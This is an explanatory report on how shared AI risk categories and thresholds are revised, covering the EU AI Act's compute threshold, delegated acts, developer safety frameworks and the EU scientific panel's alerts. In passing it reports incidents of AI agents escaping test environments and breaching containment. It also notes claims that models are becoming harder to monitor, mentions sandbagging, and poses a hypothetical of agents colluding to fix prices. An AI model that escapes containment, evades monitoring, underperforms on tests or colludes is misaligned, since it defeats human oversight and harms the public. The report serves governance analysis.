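# How shared AI risk categories and thresholds are revised when new risks emerge

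## What are the shared AI risk categories and thresholds, and what counts as revising them?

Companies that build the most capable AI models, and the governments that regulate them, mostly watch for the same few dangers. They define risk categories, which are kinds of harm, such as cyber offence, that people must assess under a law, code or company policy. They also set thresholds, which are levels of computing power, ability or income above which extra duties apply. Companies use the categories to decide what to test for and the thresholds to decide when they must act on a result.

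Shared AI risk categories and thresholds go out of date when models gain abilities that nobody had listed. The text then has to be changed by whichever body is responsible for it, and there are several. The European Union has put its lists into a law and a code, some US states have put theirs into statutes, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes voluntary guidance, and developers write their own policies.

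### The categories

The EU has the tidiest version of the list. Its AI Act puts extra duties on the companies behind "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the Act's class for the most capable models. A company can show that it complies by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. As the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET) explains, companies that follow the Code's safety chapter must always assess four risks:

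- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, which people in the field shorten to CBRN. The worry is that a model supplies expertise that somebody lacks and needs for a weapon.
- Cyber offence, where a model finds and exploits software flaws, or runs whole attacks.
- Loss of control, where people can no longer direct, modify or shut down an AI system.
- Harmful manipulation, where somebody uses a model to change what people believe or do, systematically and in situations where a lot hangs on it.

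*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists twenty-one companies as signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Most of the others have no model advanced enough for that chapter to be relevant.

Developers have been writing their own lists of risks since 2023, in documents generally called frontier AI safety frameworks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most of these frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, advanced cyber capabilities and advanced autonomous behaviour. Several developers added sections on manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) during 2025. A minority of frameworks also cover harms such as child sexual exploitation or unlawful discrimination at scale.

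The list of risk categories is only loosely shared, as three developers' documents show: Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026 version), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version effective 8 July 2026), and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (updated April 2025).

| | CBRN | Cyber offence | Loss of control (nearest entry) | Harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
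| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Machine learning R&D and misalignment | Yes |
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological only | No threshold | Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings; automated R&D | No threshold |
| OpenAI | Chemical and biological; nuclear and radiological under study | Yes | AI self-improvement; some related abilities under study | Removed |

The OpenAI row may become outdated. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting its framework, much of which dates back to 2023, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. An empty cell doesn't mean a company ignores the risk. Anthropic, for example, signed the Code, so it has undertaken to assess cyber offence in Europe whether or not its own policy sets a threshold for it.

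Sharing a list saves effort, since a company can run one set of tests to satisfy several overseers, but everyone who uses the list has the same gaps. Suppose five overseers each have a 30% chance of leaving a new risk off their list. If they work independently, the chance that all five omit it is 0.3^5, or about one in 400. If they all copy one list, it is 30%. (These figures are invented, and real overseers fall somewhere between independence and copying.) There is some evidence that such gaps exist. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and most scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The scores cover only written commitments, and staff may do more in practice. But lawmakers in the EU and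 California now build on these documents, so a risk missing from a company's framework can also be missing from the regulator's view of that company. Signatories of the Code also undertake to look for other systemic risks, but the four named risks are the only ones they can never skip.

### The thresholds

Most thresholds use one of three yardsticks: computing power, capability or revenue.

The best-known compute threshold is the EU's. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, part of the AI Act, regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic calculations. A chip that did 10^15 useful operations every second would need more than 300 years to reach that threshold, and 10,000 such chips would need less than twelve days. Developers can work out a model's training compute before training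 starts, but compute is only a stand-in for danger. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter warned, in a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that the threshold might soon stop singling out the most advanced models.

A capability threshold describes the danger itself. One of Anthropic's covers AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them to catastrophic effect. This is much closer to what people fear than a count of operations, but much harder to measure. Someone, usually a company employee, has to judge whether the help is "significant." Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because they used terms like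 "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions.

Revenue thresholds classify companies rather than models. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI developers, imposes its heaviest duties only on those that have gross annual revenue above $500 million and have also crossed a compute threshold. Revenue is easy to audit, and the threshold spares small firms the paperwork. But revenue doesn't measure how dangerous a model is, so a company with low revenue and a very capable model would be exempt from those duties.

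### Five changes that people call "revision"

News reports use "updated its safety rules" for several different kinds of events. Five are worth distinguishing because they take different amounts of work and have different effects.

One way to revise a framework is to add a category, as Google DeepMind did on 22 September 2025 when it added harmful manipulation to its own. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a new "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, meaning the level at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without precautions. A DeepMind representative told Axios that the company had developed a new suite of evaluations for the capability (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

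A threshold can move while its category stays the same. Anthropic moved one on 26 May 2026, for novel chemical and biological weapons, and another on 8 July, for automated research. The July change shows how small a revision can be. Anthropic treats the research threshold as crossed if its models could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates to two years' worth in one and automation is plausibly a large part of the cause. The company decided that the threshold would not be crossed if progress merely held steady when it would have slowed a lot without AI tools, reasoning that a steady trend gives no strong reason to expect acceleration. A reader could fairly call that a clarification, but it also settles a doubtful case in favour of "not crossed".

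*Applying an existing category to a new case* does not change the category's wording. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was about to release, had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model is at that level if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems by itself, or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named Astra its first model at that level. The consequences were large even though the category's wording had not changed. The main reason to count such cases separately is that they show that a list works for the risks already on it, but not how fast anyone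 can add a new one.

*Adding a duty or a ban.* DeepMind's September 2025 update also added a duty. The company already reviewed a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable, before launching a model that had reached a critical level. The update extended these reviews to large-scale use inside Google of models that could greatly speed up AI research. A legislature can go further than a company and forbid a use altogether.

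In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported for Fortune that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its Model Spec (which sets out how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In July the EU published its Code, which included manipulation among its four compulsory risks, and OpenAI signed it. In September DeepMind added a manipulation category to its own framework. Both companies could read much the same public research, so the evidence alone cannot explain why they decided differently.

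Some changes don't fit neatly into any one of these types. OpenAI keeps a set of "research categories", including long-range autonomy and sandbagging (a model deliberately underperforming on tests), for risks that it studies but that don't yet meet its conditions for full tracking. DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" in April 2026 to catch less extreme risks earlier. In October 2024, Anthropic turned its threshold for autonomous replication, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running, into a "checkpoint". Reaching the checkpoint triggers more testing and faster preparation of safeguards, whereas reaching the old threshold triggered the stronger safeguards themselves. A sensible way to classify such cases is by what the organisation must newly do or may now stop doing, more than by the label.

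### Revision lag

Revision lag is the time from the first public evidence of a risk to the date a changed rule applies. It has three stages.

Detection runs from that first evidence until a body with the power to change the list takes the risk up. Decision runs from there until the body adopts a new text. Application runs from adoption until the new text takes effect. Written as a sum:

lag = (taken up − first evidence) + (adopted − taken up) + (applies − adopted)

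This split matters because different people are responsible for each part, and fixing one may not help another. More people looking for new risks would shorten detection but wouldn't speed up a slow legislature. A company can apply a revision without delay. Under its policy, Anthropic publishes each new version on or before the day it takes effect, whereas lawmakers usually give firms months or years to prepare.

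The number of versions a company issues is a poor measure of how long it takes to respond to a new risk, because a revision may not address one. Google DeepMind issued four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026. Anthropic issued nine between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. But the version of 29 April 2026 dealt with briefings for the trust that oversees the company and external review of its risk reports, not with any new risk.

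The lag between early evidence of a risk and a rule change is hard to measure for two reasons. First, the starting date is a matter of judgment, since early evidence is often a single test result that reasonable people dispute, and staff inside a company may have known earlier. Second, some risks have not yet led to a rule change. Averaging only completed revisions leaves these out and makes the procedures look faster than they are, so an accurate measure has to include the open cases and how long each has been open.

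### Reliability

A procedure can be fast without being reliable. Here, a procedure is reliable if it catches real risks, avoids false alarms, and bases changes to the list on evidence.

The first two conflict. A list that includes every worry will miss few risks, but it will overload testers with work on harms that never occur. Anthropic's old replication threshold looks like a false alarm caught in time. Anthropic concluded that the abilities in question, at the level it had first set, would not have required the stronger safeguards. False alarms are hard to count because, when a company lists a risk, takes precautions and no harm follows, an outsider can't easily tell whether the precautions worked or the danger never existed.

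A company can be open about its reasons for changing a policy even when evidence did not drive the change. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and stopped promising to bring its own models' risk down to an acceptable level regardless of what rivals did. It said that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the world might end up less safe. That argument may be right, but it concerns competitors' behaviour and is not evidence that the models had become less dangerous. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. They point out that outsiders cannot easily tell weakening from legitimate adaptation when a company publishes no log of its changes and reasons. Signatories of the Code have undertaken to attach such a log to every update of their frameworks.

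## How can the EU change the threshold for models with systemic risk?

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is part of a law, so the European Commission has to follow a set procedure to change it, whereas a developer can change its own framework as soon as its leaders agree. The threshold determines which companies must look for new risks. If a company's models fall outside the "systemic risk" class, this part of the AI Act does not require it to assess cyber offence, loss of control or any risk the EU might add later.

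### How a model enters the class

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Regulators assess them with technical tools such as benchmarks. These rules come from the Commission's consolidated text of the Act as it stood on 27 July 2026, when a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI amended it.

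Testing every model against that definition would be slow, so Article 51(2) presumes that a model meets it if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A model that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train is therefore in the class before anyone has tested it, and stays there unless somebody disproves the presumption. A model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP can still be in the class, but someone has to show that it belongs there.

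Companies count their own training compute. Under *Article 52* of the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. Since companies usually plan the compute for a large training run in advance, the notice can fall due before training ends. Under one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles), the total also includes compute used for generating synthetic training data and for fine-tuning.

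When a company notifies the Commission about its model, it can also argue that the model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. The burden of proof is on the company, and the Commission must reject arguments that fall short. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that these arguments must be based on the model's capabilities. For example, a company might train a model with 10^25 FLOP, find that it performs poorly, and submit the test results as evidence.

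For models below the threshold, the Commission can designate them one at a time, either on its own initiative or after a formal warning from the EU's panel of independent scientists. It has to apply the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. As enacted in 2024, the annex lists seven:

- the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a model
- the quality or size of the training data
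- the training compute
- the kinds of input and output that the model handles
- its results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomous it is
- its reach among businesses, with a presumption of high impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end-users

The recital on designation, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls for an overall assessment of the criteria, so no single one is decisive. Because the criteria include a model's reach as well as its ability, the Commission could in principle designate a fairly ordinary model that a great many businesses depend on. A company that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment, but only after six months and with new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the company must wait another six months before asking again.

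### What "shall adopt ... when necessary" requires

To change the threshold for all models, the Commission must adopt a delegated act. Such an act lets it amend or supplement non-essential parts of an EU law unless the European Parliament or the Council (the member states' ministers) objects. Rebuttals and designations affect only how a single model is classified.

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt" delegated acts to amend the thresholds, and to supplement the benchmarks and indicators, "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". Under Article 52, it "is empowered" to amend Annex XIII. The Commission therefore has a duty to act if the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art, but it can choose whether to amend Annex XIII.

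The phrase "when necessary" is vague because the article sets no review date and names no event, such as a certain number of models crossing the threshold, that would require a change. In practice, the Commission decides this for itself, at least initially. When a law doesn't specify timing, the Commission can choose when to adopt measures of this kind, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Lawmakers do sometimes set deadlines. The Digital Omnibus, as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law library, gives the Commission until 2 August 2027 to adopt delegated acts on overlaps between the AI Act and product-safety laws.

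A member state or the European Parliament can sue the Commission for failing to do something that EU law requires. Sweden did this over hormone-disrupting chemicals, and in 2015 the EU's General Court ruled against the Commission for not adopting delegated acts. But that law had set a deadline, which the Commission had missed. A claimant relying on Article 51(3) would have to persuade judges that a change to the threshold had become necessary, and EU judges usually give the Commission wide discretion on technical questions.

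Such a claimant could at least cite Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, who told Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, that the threshold "should be adjusted over time" and supplemented with benchmarks and indicators of capability. This comes close to admitting that the threshold needs to change, but it is only a press statement and gives no date.

Article 51(3) also does not specify whether the threshold should go up or down. It names two developments that could justify a change, algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms let a developer reach a given level of ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Better hardware makes 10^25 FLOP cheaper, so more companies can afford it, which is a reason to raise the threshold if the EU wants the class to include only the leading models. The Commission can therefore accept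 that the threshold is out of date without knowing what to replace it with.

### How long a delegated act takes

The Commission drafts a text and consults experts from every member state, as Article 97 requires (reproduced as amended in 2026 in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI*). It then normally puts the draft online for four weeks for public comment. This step comes from its general rules on law-making; Article 97 mentions only the experts. The Commission may revise the draft before adopting it, and it notifies the Parliament and the Council immediately after adoption.

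The Parliament and the Council have three months to object after the Commission notifies them of the act, and either can extend this period by another three months. Either can block the act by objecting, but neither can amend it. If both tell the Commission early that they won't object, the act can enter into force sooner. Objecting takes a majority of all members of the Parliament, or a large weighted majority of governments in the Council. So France and Germany couldn't block a new threshold by themselves, or force the Commission to propose one.

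The table gives a rough time for each step, counted from the day the Commission settles on a change. Only the objection period comes from the Act. The four weeks of feedback are Commission practice, and the other figures are estimates.

| Step | Shortest case | Realistic case |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting and consulting member states' experts | 1 month | 4 months |
| Public feedback | 1 month | 1 month |
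| Revising, translating and adopting | A few days | 2 months |
| Objection period | 1 month, if Parliament and Council both clear the act early | 3 months |
| Publication and entry into force | A few days | 1 month |
| Total | About 3 months | About 11 months |

An extended objection period would bring the realistic total to about 14 months. The shortest case is probably unrealistic for this threshold. Raising it would free some companies from duties and lowering it would add duties for others, so someone in the Parliament or the Council is likely to want the full three months.

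After the Commission adopts a delegated act to change the threshold, the Parliament and the Council have at most six months to object. The AI Act doesn't limit how long the Commission can take before adoption.

The Commission also holds this power for only five years at a time, starting from 1 August 2024. The term renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal at least three months before it ends. The Commission has to report on its use of the power at least nine months before the end of the first term, around the start of November 2028. The Parliament or the Council can also revoke the power at any time. Acts already in force would stay in force, so the latest threshold would remain, and only an ordinary law could then change it.

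### Too many models, or the wrong ones?

Critics say that the threshold covers too many models and misses some that matter.

The number of models above 10^25 FLOP is uncertain because companies often don't publish their training compute. Outsiders rely on estimates, above all those of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the largest training runs, but second-hand reports of its data disagree. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) put the count at more than 30 in May 2026, but labelled its own evidence weak. Another Tech Jacks Solutions report, based on Epoch's data for April, gave 12 "notable" models. Developers are unlikely to have released that many more models in a month, so the two figures probably follow different counting rules. The higher figure fits better with Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), an April article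 for the news service MLex, which said that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months.

The EU chose the 10^25 FLOP threshold in 2023, when very few models had needed that much compute to train. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, argues that the threshold is now "too blunt" and covers less capable models than lawmakers intended. It recommends a quick delegated act to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. With the 10,000 chips from the earlier example, a developer would reach the new threshold after about 116 days of training instead of twelve.

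A company with a weaker model can already rebut the presumption of systemic risk without a change to the threshold, which works for occasional cases. But the Act allows this only "exceptionally". If most models above the threshold are no longer among the most advanced, most would need an exception, each with its own file and decision.

The better reply, in my view of the arguments' weight, would be about danger.

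The disagreement over raising the threshold is largely about whether the systemic-risk class should cover only the most advanced models or every model above a fixed level of danger. A model that could help somebody build a weapon in 2024 can still do so after its rivals have overtaken it, so if the class is meant to catch dangerous models, progress elsewhere is no reason to remove one. But the Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, which supports those who want a higher threshold.

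The opposite complaint is that training compute is a poor guide to ability. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) gives three reasons: efficiency, distillation and reinforcement learning. Regnier conceded the point about efficiency, saying the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown that companies can reach frontier capabilities with less compute. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The compute used to generate those outputs counts toward the small model's total, but it can be a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the large model. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, can add a lot of ability with comparatively little compute.

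A threshold based on training compute also leaves out the compute that models use to answer questions. Some models give better answers when they work through a problem at length before replying, so two models with the same training compute can perform very differently if one gets a hundred times as long to work on each answer.

The Act's remedy for all of these is designation. Regnier pointed to this power, which lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, act on a model's capabilities regardless of its compute. This answers the legal objection, but designation is still difficult in practice. Officials have to notice the model, test it and then defend their decision, and LexisNexis described the Commission as under-resourced for the job. Adding benchmarks by delegated act would help more, because companies would then know in advance which results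 count.

Even the compute threshold relies on companies to report accurate figures. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which The Future Society, two other civil-society groups and several researchers asked the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about their compute. A company that understated its total could keep its model out of the systemic-risk class until somebody noticed.

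Addressing one of the two complaints can also worsen the other. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would shorten the list, but it would also remove the presumption from every model between the old and new thresholds, including any that are unusually efficient. A single increase also wouldn't last long. If the compute in large training runs grew fourfold every year (a rate chosen for illustration), it would offset a tenfold increase in the threshold in about 20 months. If a revision takes 11 months, the Commission would have to start the next one about nine months after the last took effect.

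### What has happened to the review

The Commission did much of the preparation between September 2024 and June 2025, when its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, coordinated a pool of outside experts. The experts produced six reports, including one on training compute thresholds and others on how to categorise models (European Commission, 2025).

A change looked close in July 2025. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported on 30 July that the Commission would tell member states about its plan to update the threshold at an AI Board meeting on 18 September. France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, supported a revision with a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already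 contained a rebuttal procedure, so presumably they wanted a clearer or easier one.

Bertuzzi also reported that the Commission preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital rules. This made sense because a delegated act needs no new law. The simplification effort produced the Digital Omnibus, which became law in July 2026, but the delegated act did not appear. The Omnibus amended many parts of the AI Act, but not Articles 51 and 52.

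The next sign came in February 2026, from an internal Commission note that MLex had seen. According to LexisNexis, the Commission kept the review of the compute threshold among its priorities for the year, ranked below a measure on how it would enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It moved systemic-risk criteria to a list of "de-prioritised" items, though it was unclear whether that ruled them out for 2026. If these were the Annex XIII criteria, as seems likely, the Commission was still reviewing the compute threshold but had set aside work on the criteria that help it designate capable models below that threshold as having systemic risk.

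In April 2026 Bertuzzi found that the Commission still had not committed to an update, although experts and governments had asked for one. He described the issue as a test of how far regulators can adapt to the market while keeping the law predictable. Predictability is a fair concern, because a company planning a training run that will take most of a year wants to know whether the finished model will be classified as having systemic risk.

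Delay in changing the threshold has mattered more since 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained its enforcement powers over these companies. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, officials can request information, ask for access to a model, require a company to reduce a risk, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover. The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, which probably softens the effect on companies whose models have fallen behind, but those companies are still legally exposed under a threshold that the Commission's spokesperson has said should change.

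Judging by its public announcements, the Commission had not adopted a new threshold by the end of November 2026. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that a parliamentary researcher updated on 21 October 2026, lists seven milestones up to August 2028, none of which is a change to the threshold. The AI Board heard a review of technological developments on 18 November, but Uuk's summary of the meeting includes no item on the threshold. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published a week later, covers the panel's early work on evaluations and the main risk categories but does not mention the threshold. Officials may be drafting an act in private, so this does not prove that the review has stopped.

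By then, sixteen months had passed since Bertuzzi's first report. On the realistic schedule of 11 months, an act begun when that report came out would have taken effect around the end of June 2026, just before the enforcement powers did. If the Commission adopted an act in December 2026 and the objection period ran its normal course, it would take effect in March 2027 at the earliest.

The Commission had not announced the designation of any individual model either. This does not necessarily indicate a problem. The best-known frontier models were probably all trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so their developers have to notify the Commission anyway. There may have been few candidates below that threshold, or little effort to find them.

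Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. It sets no deadline for the first list, and the Commission does not appear to have published one. Without the list, outsiders can't check estimates of how many models are in the class or find out whether any company has successfully rebutted the presumption.

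## What can the EU's scientific panel do about a new risk?

The AI Office uses thresholds to decide which models to watch, but someone still has to notice when a model becomes dangerous in a way that nobody planned for. The AI Act gives part of that job to a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), Article 68 of the Act has the panel advise the AI Office on which models belong in the systemic-risk class, help it develop tests and benchmarks, and support national regulators on request. The panel's strongest tool is the "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office about a particular model.

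### How a qualified alert works

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which sets the panel's working rules, lets members start preparing an alert whenever they choose, without a request from the AI Office.

The European Commission's *Article 90*, the official text of that part of the Act, requires the panel to have reason to suspect either that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that a model meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class.

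The concrete-risk ground matters most for new dangers because it isn't tied to any list. A risk can be concrete and identifiable even if it appears nowhere in the Code of Practice. The classification ground suits a model that was left out of the class, such as a very capable distilled model trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP. On either ground, the panel needs only "reason to suspect", which is much less than proof.

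The alert has to name a point of contact at the company and describe the facts and the panel's reasons for raising it. Members can add anything else they think relevant, including information they gathered themselves.

At least a simple majority of the panel's members must then vote for the alert, which means 31 if all 60 seats are filled. The majority is of all members rather than of votes cast, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. The panel may be able to avoid this by using a "silence procedure", in which a proposal normally passes unless somebody objects by a deadline. Its rules of procedure have to cover this kind of voting, but the implementing regulation doesn't settle whether the panel can use it for alerts.

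Once the AI Office has a complete alert, it has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act. If it decides not to, it closes the alert. It can also ask the panel for more information, in which case the two weeks start when the information arrives. This delay is reasonable because officials shouldn't open cases on thin evidence, but it also gives the AI Office an easy way to put off a decision.

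If the AI Office wants to act, it first informs the AI Board, which represents the member states. The panel's secretariat then appoints a lead member, called the rapporteur, and two contributors to advise the Commission on what to do.

The Commission can then use its increasingly tough enforcement powers. Under Article 91 it can request information. Under Article 92 it can evaluate the model, and it can appoint panel members as testers. Under Article 93 it can ask the provider to reduce the risk or take the model off the market.

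An alert can also lead the Commission to designate a model as having systemic risk. The company would then have to assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and meet cybersecurity requirements.

The Commission doesn't need an alert to do most of this. In August 2026, soon after its enforcement powers began, it sent information requests to all the leading AI companies, as Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Portuguese journalists (Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*). An alert adds a deadline, so officials have to make a decision about a model they might otherwise have left alone, knowing that most of the EU's scientific advisers are worried.

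The AI Office must give reasons when it turns down the panel's request for information, but the implementing regulation doesn't require reasons for closing an alert.

### What an alert leaves unchanged

An alert concerns a model. It doesn't add a risk category, and it doesn't move a threshold.

Suppose power companies in several countries sold electricity through agents built on the same model, and researchers found that the agents had learned to keep prices high together. None of the Code's four named risks fits this case well. The panel could still send an alert, and the AI Office could question the developer, test the model and ask for changes. But none of this would add price-fixing to the Code's list or require other developers to test for it, and a rival's model with the same tendency would need a separate case.

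The panel can influence the general rules more slowly, through advice. If its members helped to build a benchmark that identified dangerous models better than training compute does, the Commission could write that benchmark into the law by delegated act. A series of alerts about one unlisted risk would also be strong evidence that the list needed changing. In each case the Commission would decide whether to act, and the implementing regulation doesn't oblige it to revise anything in response to the panel's advice.

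It is also unclear how far the panel's alerts could cover a model before it goes on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. A new danger may well appear first in those models, while a developer is testing them or using them internally. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, people familiar with the Commission's thinking believe that the summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke out of test environments, could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research despite the exemption. Neither the Commission nor a court had settled the point when Bloomberg reported this in early December 2026.

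### Asking a company for evidence

Panel members who suspect a problem may need documents that only the developer has. If a third of the members agree (20 out of 60), the rapporteur for a task can ask the AI Office to have the Commission request information from the developer. This takes fewer votes than an alert.

The rapporteur has to show that the panel can't do its task without the information, and that the request goes no further than the task needs. Once the request is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to weigh the panel's need against the company's interest in protecting its trade secrets. If the Office agrees, it "may" prepare a request for the Commission to send to the company. It also has to report regularly to the AI Board on the panel's requests and its decisions, so member states would at least notice a pattern of refusals.

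If a request for documents is approved, only the rapporteur and the contributors can read them, and only for a limited time. The rapporteur must first promise to use the documents solely for the stated purpose and describe how they will be kept safe. The AI Office can still withhold them if it foresees a security risk.

These restrictions protect companies from leaks, and companies would probably fight broader access. But the voting rule for alerts requires 31 members to vote, and typically only three would have seen the evidence. At least 28 would therefore have to trust their colleagues' account of documents they can't read, and the duty of confidentiality might limit how much those colleagues could tell them.

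Members preparing an alert on their own initiative face another obstacle, because only a rapporteur can request a company's documents. The regulation is inconsistent about who appoints the rapporteur. One article says the Commission does, in consultation with the panel's chair, while another mentions the secretariat, which the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre run together. Either way, members seem to need cooperation from Commission staff before they can ask for the documents.

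The panel could base an alert on published research, incident reports or its own experiments. Three members can also ask the chair to arrange a hearing with companies, researchers or other outsiders, and the Commission must publish who took part and what they concluded. A hearing may be especially useful when a risk is new and the developer hasn't studied it.

### From the law to the first meetings

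It took the EU 22 months from the start of the AI Act to appoint the panel.

| Date | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | AI Act enters into force | Legal basis for the panel |
| 7 March 2025 | Commission adopts the implementing regulation | Rules on membership, alerts and information requests |
| 16 June to 14 September 2025 | Call for experts | Hundreds of applications |
| 1 June 2026 | Commission appoints the panel | 60 members on two-year terms |
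| Summer 2026 | First regular meeting, held online | No published findings |
| 9 October 2026 | Special meeting | Questions for OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 23 November 2026 | Second regular meeting | Plans for the panel's first work areas |

The longest wait was for the appointments, which came eight and a half months after applications closed. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts to monitor models between August 2025, when developers' duties began, and August 2026, when the Commission's full powers began. For ten of those twelve months, there was no panel to send alerts. The AI Office could have done little with an alert anyway, since it could engage with companies only informally until 2 August 2026, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually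 Have?*.

The panel had held its first meeting by about the time enforcement began. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* mentions the meeting but does not describe the discussion. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

The special meeting in October was closer to what the panel is for. As the European Commission describes it on its page about the panel, members discussed three things:

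- incidents in which people lost control of models
- how well people can still monitor models
- recursive self-improvement, where AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same

Virkkunen took part in the meeting, and afterwards panel members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies whose agents had escaped. The European Commission asked them about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the breach had affected the EU, and what they had since changed in their risk assessment and security. According to Uuk's summary of press coverage, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are getting harder to monitor. That topic had been on the panel's agenda in October, but the Commission hasn't published which questions came from the panel.

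Virkkunen dated the follow-up questions to 6 November, four weeks after the meeting. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission approached the companies in October, so there may have been more than one round. Bloomberg reported that by early December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, but the Commission's spokesperson would confirm only the information requests.

At the November meeting, the AI Office briefed members on its first enforcement actions and on where it wanted scientific help. The panel then discussed how to begin work on five areas: evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks, CBRN risks, and loss of control. Apart from evaluations and the rather loose "socio-technical risks", these are the four risks the Code already names. Starting there is sensible, because companies have to assess those risks now and the AI Office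 has to judge their work, but it means the panel's early effort goes mostly to known dangers. Recursive self-improvement, which was on the October agenda, isn't named among the five, though members could take it up under loss of control. The AI Office also invited members to propose their own topics, which would be the best way for them to raise an unlisted risk.

There is no public record of a qualified alert up to early December 2026. Neither the Commission's page about the panel, updated on 5 November, nor its account of the November meeting mentions one. An alert could exist without outsiders knowing, because the regulation doesn't list alerts among the documents the Commission must publish. The Commission must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, with exceptions to protect trade secrets and the EU's strategic interests.

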